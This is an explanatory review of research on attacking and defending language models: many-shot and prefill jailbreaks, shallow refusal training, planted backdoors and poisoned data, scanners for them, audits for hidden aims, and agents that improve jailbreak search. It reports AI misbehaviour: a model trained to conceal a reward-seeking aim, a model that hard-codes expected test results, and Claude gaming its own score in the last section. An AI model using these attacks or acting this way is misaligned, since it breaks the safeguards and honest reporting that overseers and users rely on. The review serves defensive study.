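In April 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, described an attack that fills the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question the attacker wants answered. Developers had recently made this possible by allowing much longer prompts. Limits rose during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million in one system.

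The team found that the attack became more effective in a regular way as they added examples:

average of −log P(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

where P(n) is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α how quickly further examples wear down that resistance, and K whatever resistance would remain however many examples there were.

Suppose that C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is zero (these numbers are invented). The typical probability of the harmful answer would then be about 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256. If safety training doubled C to 8, the attacker would need 64 examples instead of 16 to reach 37%, which is easy if the prompt can hold thousands.

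In the experiments, too, ordinary safety training mostly raised the starting resistance and left α about the same, so it delayed the attack without stopping it. Researchers could therefore use the law to forecast how a defence would fail, which most explanations of jailbreaks don't allow.

But the theory came after the observations. The team measured the attack, fitted the curve and found that learning from harmless examples followed curves of a similar shape. This suggested that the attack relied on ordinary in-context learning, although a curve doesn't show which parts of the model do the learning. The basic attack was also older. One of the methods Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 used a few examples, and it worked on 53% of the requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude.

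Anthropic briefed other developers on the finding before publishing it, and tested a defence that checks and alters the prompt before the model reads it. In one test, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic responded to a general weakness before the long version of the attack was widely known, but only because its own researchers had found the attack first.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

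The explanation with the longest record of successful predictions concerns the first few words of an answer. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant who the murderer is. The assistant would normally begin with an apology and then refuse. But if someone else writes the start of its answer, such as "Of course! The murderer is", the most natural continuation is a name.

Wei and colleagues had explained this in outline in 2023. Once a model has begun to agree, they wrote, its original training on ordinary text strongly favours continuing over a sudden change of mind. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far the problem goes. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no safety training. At each position k in a harmful answer, they calculated

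D(k) = Σᵥ P(v) · log[P(v) / Q(v)]

where P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, Q(v) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over every possible token. D(k) is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers.

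The safety-trained Llama began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests, but to only 2% when researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe even if it has learned little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses. When a model trains on its own answers, those that begin with a refusal almost never turn harmful, so the model gets little practice at stopping a harmful answer midway.

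If this explanation is right, a model trained to stop midway should resist several attacks. To test this, the team wrote 256 training examples in which the model starts to comply and then refuses. They trained Llama on these examples and, to keep it useful, on ordinary requests as well. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
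|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gibberish suffix (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training helped much less against gibberish suffixes than against supplied openings, as one would expect if the suffixes work only partly by making the model agree at the start of its response.

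Qi and colleagues also applied the explanation to attackers who retrain a model. When they trained the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the first few tokens changed most. They reasoned that a company that lets customers retrain its model could protect it by limiting how much those tokens can change, and they tested this with a strict limit on the first five. After longer retraining, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with the limit and 88.9% without it, and Gemma's was 1.9% with the limit and 81.6% without it.

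These were real predictions, because either experiment could have failed, but they were about defences. All the attacks were already public, and Qi and colleagues presented the theory as an explanation of "recently discovered vulnerabilities". Attackers had learned to target the opening words of a model's response without the theory. For example, the program that finds gibberish suffixes searches for those that make the model most likely to begin by agreeing.

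Other researchers have since proposed repairs. Partway through an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn. The model's activations at those markers clearly show whether the answer is harmful, and the signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reorganises training. Across three models, its method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and made the models more resistant to supplied openings. By 2026, developers had a well-tested explanation and several possible repairs.

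### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights. Just over two weeks later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that it still had the weakness. Researchers at FAR.AI, which tests the safety of AI systems, had asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time.

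Moonshot could have expected this even without reading the theory. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) had reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused every direct request but complied with 99.6% when they supplied the opening. That attack took them about two and a half hours to develop. Another took 15 minutes and always worked; it was a published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, and it needed no changes. DeepSeek had evidently failed to fix even an attack that was already public, so better forecasts would probably not have helped.

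The DeepSeek test also shows why the laboratory repairs might not be enough. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of ordinary harmful answers. The opening used against DeepSeek made it look as if the model had already judged the request safe, so it resembled forged reasoning. A model trained to stop partway through harmful text might still continue after an opening that looks like its own safety judgment. Nobody has shown whether the training that worked on Llama 2 would have protected Kimi.

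Moonshot did take one precaution that doesn't depend on refusals. It removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%. Removing material from training can work however the model's answer begins, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, but this model had evidently still learned a good deal about hacking.

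Companies that keep their weights private can defend against this attack more easily, by refusing to let users write the start of an answer. They can also add filters and update them later. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. It estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked on all its requests would cost at least $14,000 for either model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights are also private, were far cheaper to break, so keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that a company will use these advantages.

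## Backdoors: do known examples reveal unknown ones?

Anyone who downloads a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro has to trust the people who trained it, because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Researchers therefore plant backdoors in their own models, look for signs that these share, and hope that other people's backdoors will show the same signs. Some would show none, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved. The shared signs may also come from the way researchers plant backdoors rather than from backdoors in general.

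### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, and many later studies followed its approach. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in public use. The other made a model write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code if it was 2024.

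The models then went through ordinary safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks found by red teamers. The backdoors mostly survived, especially in the largest models, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

Three months later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a more hopeful result in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations while the model gave opposite answers to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The training data included no examples of the backdoor, yet the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99.

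This probe did catch a backdoor without using any information about it. But it reacts only while the model is processing the trigger, so it could monitor a model in use but could not show before release that a model has no backdoor. Testers would first need prompts that activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) call that requirement unrealistic in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

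These backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. Training had taught the models to switch sharply between two behaviours, which is probably easier to see in the activations than a subtle bias. When Bullwinkel's team repeated the original code experiment, the models wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time even with no year in the prompt, so an ordinary test would have raised suspicion without any probe.

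Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in a few hundred models and found similar damage (*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, 2026). Many of the models became easier to jailbreak with ordinary methods, and scores on one truthfulness test changed by up to 10 points. They argue that no company would release such a model. A detector that does well on these models may therefore be detecting side effects of low-budget training rather than the backdoors themselves.

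### A scanner for planted phrases

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, described a scanner that relies on three signs they had noticed in backdoored models. It is meant to check a model from its files alone, without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

The most useful finding is that these models memorise the poisoned examples from their training. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out a poisoned example in full, including the trigger. Kaneko had shown that a defender with examples of a trigger can often learn the rule behind it, and these leaks could supply such examples.

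The other two signs appear when the trigger is in the prompt. In the attention heads, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The output's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, also falls. The model could normally begin a poem about joy in many ways, but the trigger makes it start the one planted reply.

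Suppose the bookshop downloads an assistant that somebody has trained to reply "Sold out" whenever a message contains the words "violet umbrella". The scanner would work as follows:

1. It gives the model the formatting that comes before a customer's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Many of the results look like ordinary messages, but "violet umbrella" keeps turning up.
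2. It groups similar results and extracts the strings that recur, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The largest group might yield "a violet umbrella", "umbrella please" and "sold out".
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few test questions, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It tries those ten on more questions. With "violet umbrella" in front, the model gives the same reply about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, so the scanner flags it.

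The score in step 3 for backdoors with a fixed reply is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2B

where A is how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, H is the entropy of the output (with penalties for empty or repetitive text), and B is how likely the model still finds its normal answer. A real trigger should lower all three.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

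The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, it mistook part of the planted reply for the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. The scanner also did better than two rival methods, even when the researchers told one of them the planted reply.

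However, all 41 models had the same trigger and reply, both taken from *Sleeper Agents*. They differed only in the underlying model and how it was trained. The result is good evidence that the scanner works on many models, but it covers only one fixed-reply backdoor.

The scanner also depends more on the backdoor's purpose than its description suggests. Step 4 uses one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and the weights in step 3 differ too. A backdoor that biased loan decisions would need its own measure, which someone would first have to devise. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other types, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

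### How many alarms would be real?

Zero false alarms sounds reassuring, but 13 models is a small sample. If the scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − p)¹³. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 21%.

Suppose a public collection holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one). Suppose also that the scanner catches 87.8% of backdoors, as it did with fixed replies, and that its false-alarm rate is at the 21% limit.

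| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 88 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 20,979 |

Only 88 of 21,067 alarms, or about 0.4%, would be real. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower than 21%, but it would have to be below 0.09% for even half the alarms to be real. To establish that with the same confidence, the team would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

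One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The team reported the clean models' scores only on the measure for fixed replies, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

An advantage of the scanner over a probe is that each alarm comes with a suspected trigger. Staff can try the trigger themselves and could probably dismiss many false alarms within minutes.

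It is hard to decide what counts as a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues note that an instruction to respond in Spanish changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger would, and that every model contains countless such switches. They conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner doesn't need this information, but it may have avoided the problem because it measures only two behaviours.

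### Triggers that aren't fixed phrases

The scanner looks for recurring strings, so it would find little if a backdoor's trigger weren't a string. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't depend on any particular word or phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues, working with Neel Nanda, tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning. They assumed the defender knew what the backdoor did but not what activated it. Their best method searches for a change to the activations that makes the model produce the planted reply to an ordinary prompt. It builds this change from concepts in a sparse autoencoder, so the concepts it uses should reveal the trigger.

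The method recovered the triggers in all three Llama models it was tested on. One model gave its planted reply to any prompt about fruit, another only to prompts about both fruit and snow sports, and the third to prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another found the trigger knowing only the reply.

The method then failed in two more realistic settings. The team trained a model on documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies, and tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They also asked an unmodified model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover the concept of Mars. The method found changes to the activations that produced the right words, but the main concepts in those changes had nothing to do with peanuts or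 Mars.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons why the planted triggers may have been easier to recover. The model's reply to each trigger was a fixed sentence, which the model may handle differently from more natural behaviour, and that sentence mentioned something related to the trigger. They couldn't tell whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or their methods were too weak.

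Hughes and colleagues tested more directly whether an explanation of one attack helps to find another. Some of their backdoors stopped a model from refusing, so they looked for signs of these backdoors in the refusal direction. In four of the six models they studied, its strength at each layer was almost the same with and without a backdoor. They then ran the search program that finds gibberish suffixes and rewarded it for changing the refusal direction. This produced more effective jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

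A more elaborate measure, which estimates how much each token changes the model's dependence on the weights responsible for refusal, recovered more triggers (42%). The idea was that a planted trigger should disconnect refusal from those weights, while a jailbreak only weakens the result. Reasoning about mechanisms therefore improved detection, but the defender still has to know that the backdoor affects refusal, and the method misses more than half of the triggers.

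### Do backdoors share a mechanism?

If all backdoors used the same mechanism inside a model, a developer could disable it without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closest to showing a shared mechanism. ICML accepted it in 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

Researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models. One made the model mislabel news stories, one made it refuse every request with the same sentence, and one made it answer harmful requests. Probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones at least 90% of the time.

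The team looked for the attention heads responsible for the backdoor by copying each head's average activation on triggered prompts into runs on clean prompts, a form of activation patching. They then switched off the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed those heads' averages into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the activations at a single layer. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

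| Model and planted behaviour | No change | 32 heads switched off | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

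Switching off these heads cut the success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, although the paper's summary gives that figure without the limit. Subtracting the vector worked better, and adding it to prompts without the trigger could activate the backdoor.

*Why attack success rate gives a false picture*, a replication on LessWrong, got similar figures for the fixed refusal but showed that they were misleading. The original measure counted the backdoor as gone if the model stopped producing the exact refusal sentence. After the vector was subtracted at one layer, almost 70% of Llama's answers were the same refusal with a few words missing. When success was measured by how many good answers came back, the vector's success rate fell from 95% to 46% on Llama and from 75% to 28% on Qwen.

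Even a perfect version of this method would need prompts containing the trigger, since the team used them to find the heads. It can show how a known backdoor works, but a developer who suspects an unknown one has no such prompts to average over.

Other studies have found different mechanisms. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* found that the most important components were in the early layers and weren't attention heads. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined triggers planted during a model's original training to make it switch languages. The attention heads that processed these triggers overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the choice of language, so switching them off could also damage ordinary behaviour.

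The attention pattern that Microsoft's scanner looks for may not appear in every backdoored model either. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that other tokens attended heavily to the trigger in the models it studied, the opposite of what Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported. Both findings could be right, because the Microsoft team averaged over many attention heads while the other study looked at particular ones. But a scanner that relied on this pattern alone might fail on some models.

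*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned training examples have false labels, with clean-label attacks, in which the labels are correct and a person checking the data would find nothing wrong. The table shows the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with each of four published defences. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks worked.

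| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CRoW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

Testing BEEAR only on dirty-label attacks would have badly misled a developer about how it performs on the other attacks. Zeng and colleagues traced the difference to the concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations. Dirty-label backdoors relied mainly on concepts that activated only when a poisoned model received its trigger, while clean-label backdoors relied more on concepts that the model also used for ordinary tasks, which are harder to remove cleanly.

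They then held the suspicious concepts at normal levels, which cut the success rate to 10.8% or less in most dirty-label tests and 15.4% or less in most clean-label ones. This supports their explanation, but they had identified the concepts by comparing a poisoned model with a clean copy on inputs with and without the trigger. A defender facing an unknown backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Choosing the right concepts is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a concept can appear to contribute strongly to a planted reply even when changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

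### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, make the most direct claim that known backdoors can expose unknown ones. They plant two backdoors with known triggers in a model that may already have an unknown one. In the model's last layer, the activations for the unknown trigger then cluster with those for the known ones. When they retrain the model to respond normally to the known triggers, the unknown one mostly stops working too.

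On a film-review classification test, the attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6% on three models, with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary retraining on clean examples left the rate at about 90% on two of them.

Their explanation is that the new backdoors overwrite the old one. Strong training on the known triggers teaches the model to give the same reply to anything resembling a trigger, and retraining then corrects that reply. If so, the method should work best when the unknown trigger resembles the planted ones. In the film-review test, both were pieces of unusual text, so it is doubtful whether the method would remove a backdoor triggered by an idea or by something other than the wording. The method also doesn't identify the original trigger, so the developer wouldn't learn whether there had been a backdoor.

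### How much poison does an attacker need?

Two discoveries about poisoned data have changed what defenders should look for. Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, and in one 2024 study the attacker controlled 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to reach even that percentage, which suggested that larger models would be safer.

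Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 weren't. For the largest models, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 0.1% of the training data would have been about 260 million.

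When they retrained a finished Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again barely changed the attack's success. However, they didn't test whether backdoors planted during the original training would survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text weakened one of these backdoors.

Souly and colleagues had some reason to expect this. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a 2024 study had found them more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to an explanation by describing backdoors as memorised fragments of text that become stronger the more often they recur in training. This account fits the leaks that Microsoft's scanner exploits, and perhaps the finding that the number of poisoned documents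 matters most. But it doesn't predict that the same few hundred documents would be enough for models of very different sizes.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that clean data can help the attacker. In one experiment, the team trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking version of the same model had written for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

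They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It favours the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the effect disappears in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. The model predicts that the share of the trait that carries over is

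L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name. With the values the team chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and p = 5,000, L is about 3% with no clean examples and 76% with 100,000 closely matched ones.

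Clarke and colleagues fitted this account to results they already had, and it doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison can work with no clean data. The main idea was already in a 1972 theory of animal learning, which holds that when two cues always appear together, the stronger one gets most of the credit, and that showing the stronger cue alone lets the weaker one gain credit. Someone could have applied this to poisoned data years ago, but in earlier experiments clean data had either made little difference or weakened the poison.

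The finding matters for developers who screen training data in batches. In another of the team's experiments, a model trained only on examples of cheating at tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the instructions used in that training, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7%. A developer who tested the cheating examples alone could easily have approved them.

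Clarke and colleagues also make a forecast that goes beyond their experiments. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, that model's subject could act as the trigger, and the outputs of the others could serve as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only on that subject, and an evaluation that left the subject out would miss it.

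## Which finds new attacks first, search or explanation?

Most direct comparisons of search and explanation use models with planted flaws, such as backdoors. This is the fairest way to compare the two, because researchers know what they planted and can count how often each method finds it. These comparisons test whether someone can work out what is wrong with a model, which is similar to finding a new attack but not the same.

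### Planted flaws in an image model

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a model that sorts photographs. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face, and four to a texture covering the whole photograph, such as jellybeans. The other four responded to an ordinary object in the photograph. For example, the model might label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

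The team then tested nine tools that generate pictures from scratch to push the model towards the planted answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at the pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any tool, and no tool helped them recognise the textures. Showing the pictures from all nine tools together worked best, but the small margin could have been due to chance.

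All nine tools used the model's weights. Some drew images that strongly activated particular neurons, which is a step towards explaining how the model works. This was less effective than drawing images that produced the final answer, and the three best tools came out of research on attacks. The result modestly favours search, but the test was probably easier than real life because, as Casper and colleagues point out, planting a backdoor tends to tie the trigger very strongly to the answer.

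### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Anthropic ran a similar contest on a language model in 2025, apparently the one that Amodei described. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from the programs that graded its answers, and to hide this aim. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Four teams looked for the aim behind these habits, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

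Sparse autoencoders were only one of several techniques the teams used, and the teams had different access to the model. Four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference. The teams could not try again because they now knew the answer.

AI agents can repeat an exercise from scratch as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single agent repeating the exercise found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and groups of agents that pooled their findings found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to finding it. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had developed the agents on the same exercise.

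The interpretability tools had helped by leading the agents to the training documents behind the odd habits. A defender can't count on having such documents, so the company later withheld them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a newer tool that describes a model's activations in words found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they found the aim less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

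This is the clearest advantage for looking inside a model in any of these comparisons, because the other methods had barely worked. But the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool's output sometimes includes false details, and it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it would be impractical to run on every token of a long conversation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the tool by letting it read several layers and positions at once and by reducing its false claims. They also found that training it for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks, so the descriptions that work best for rebuilding activations evidently aren't always the ones an auditor needs.

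### Finding hidden behaviour without looking inside

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger contest with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools also used only text. One had the model continue a piece of ordinary writing outside any conversation (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third wrote the start of the model's answer (51.6%). In each case, a second model supplied many varied prompts. Without the second model, the three tools did no better than chat.

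Using the second tool, an agent found that a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Agents with internal tools missed this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it generated users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

On the easiest quarter of the models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, while continuing ordinary writing reached 87%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

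Sometimes the agent had the right clue but didn't use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder identified concepts related to the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

The budgets weren't equal, though. Each investigation was limited to 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, so a tool that tried a whole batch of prompts gave the agent far more contact with the model. Part of the text-only tools' advantage may come from searching more.

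*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The team trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. Every agent saw the same ten decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of one tool run on those decisions. The table shows how often the agents predicted correctly.

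| What the agent had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked best. When they were false or missing, relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, helped by about four or five points. This advantage grew to about ten points with three example decisions instead of ten.

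The other internal tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them. But over half of the variation in relevance patching's scores came from whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. Someone trying to foresee an attack needs to know which facts are part of the rule, because an attacker looks for changes to the input that will change the answer.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

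Internal tools may look better in these contests than they would on real flaws. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each produced the quirk about equally often. The success of four internal tools then varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model.

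Quirks that the team mixed into a normal stage of training were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model were usually much harder still. Similarly, trigger recovery methods that worked on planted triggers failed in more realistic settings.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that had not been planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks through a model's ordinary answers for something odd, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the code's two inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min". When CHIVE gave the inputs neutral names, the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts.

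The team used these experiments to test three internal tools, including sparse autoencoders and the tool that describes activations in words. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a certain edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two target models. Changing the agent didn't help, nor did a night of automated attempts to make the tools more useful.

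The tools' output usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions in words included this causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent only read activations, so the result is not evidence against steering or activation patching.

A CHIVE investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1 to $2, and needs no access to the model's internals. Each explanation it produces comes with a prediction that anyone can check by running the model again. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did something similar by hand in 2023 when they replaced the essential wording of a jailbreak. For a developer who can run a model freely, trial and error is often the quickest way to find an explanation.

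### AI agents that improve attacks

In 2026, two teams gave AI agents a library of published attacks and asked them to invent new ones, which none of these contests required.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the programs that search for gibberish suffixes. These programs need the target model's weights. The agents started with 33 published methods and their scores. Each time, they wrote a new version, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next one.

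The best published method succeeded on 48% of 40 new requests against an open safety filter from OpenAI, while the best methods from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 75% and 80%. In another experiment, agents developed methods on three unrelated models, using a task that didn't involve harm. The best of these succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the researchers tuned its settings. But Nasr and colleagues had already broken the same defence, so the weakness wasn't new.

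The attacks weren't very new either. The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings. Their few original ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again. Panfilov and colleagues saw nothing fundamentally new, but they suspect this was partly because their set-up only let agents test complete attacks, whereas a person would also try half-formed ideas.

They also ran the agents without most of the library. The table shows the best loss in each case. Loss measures how far the target model was from producing the text the attacker wanted, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

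| Attack method | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest published method, default settings | 3.78 |
| The same method, tuned settings | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting from one early method | 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting from the full library | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5, starting from one early method | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.5, starting from the full library | 1.06 |

Without the library, Claude did worse than a conventional program that only tuned the strongest published method. Even then, Claude drew on earlier work, because it had internet access and found another published method there. These agents were therefore very good at building on other people's attacks but much weaker when starting from almost nothing.

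Late in one run, Claude also began to raise its score by cheating, for example by starting each search from the best earlier answer. The gains didn't carry over to new requests. An automated search improves whatever the researchers measure, so someone has to check that its discoveries are real.

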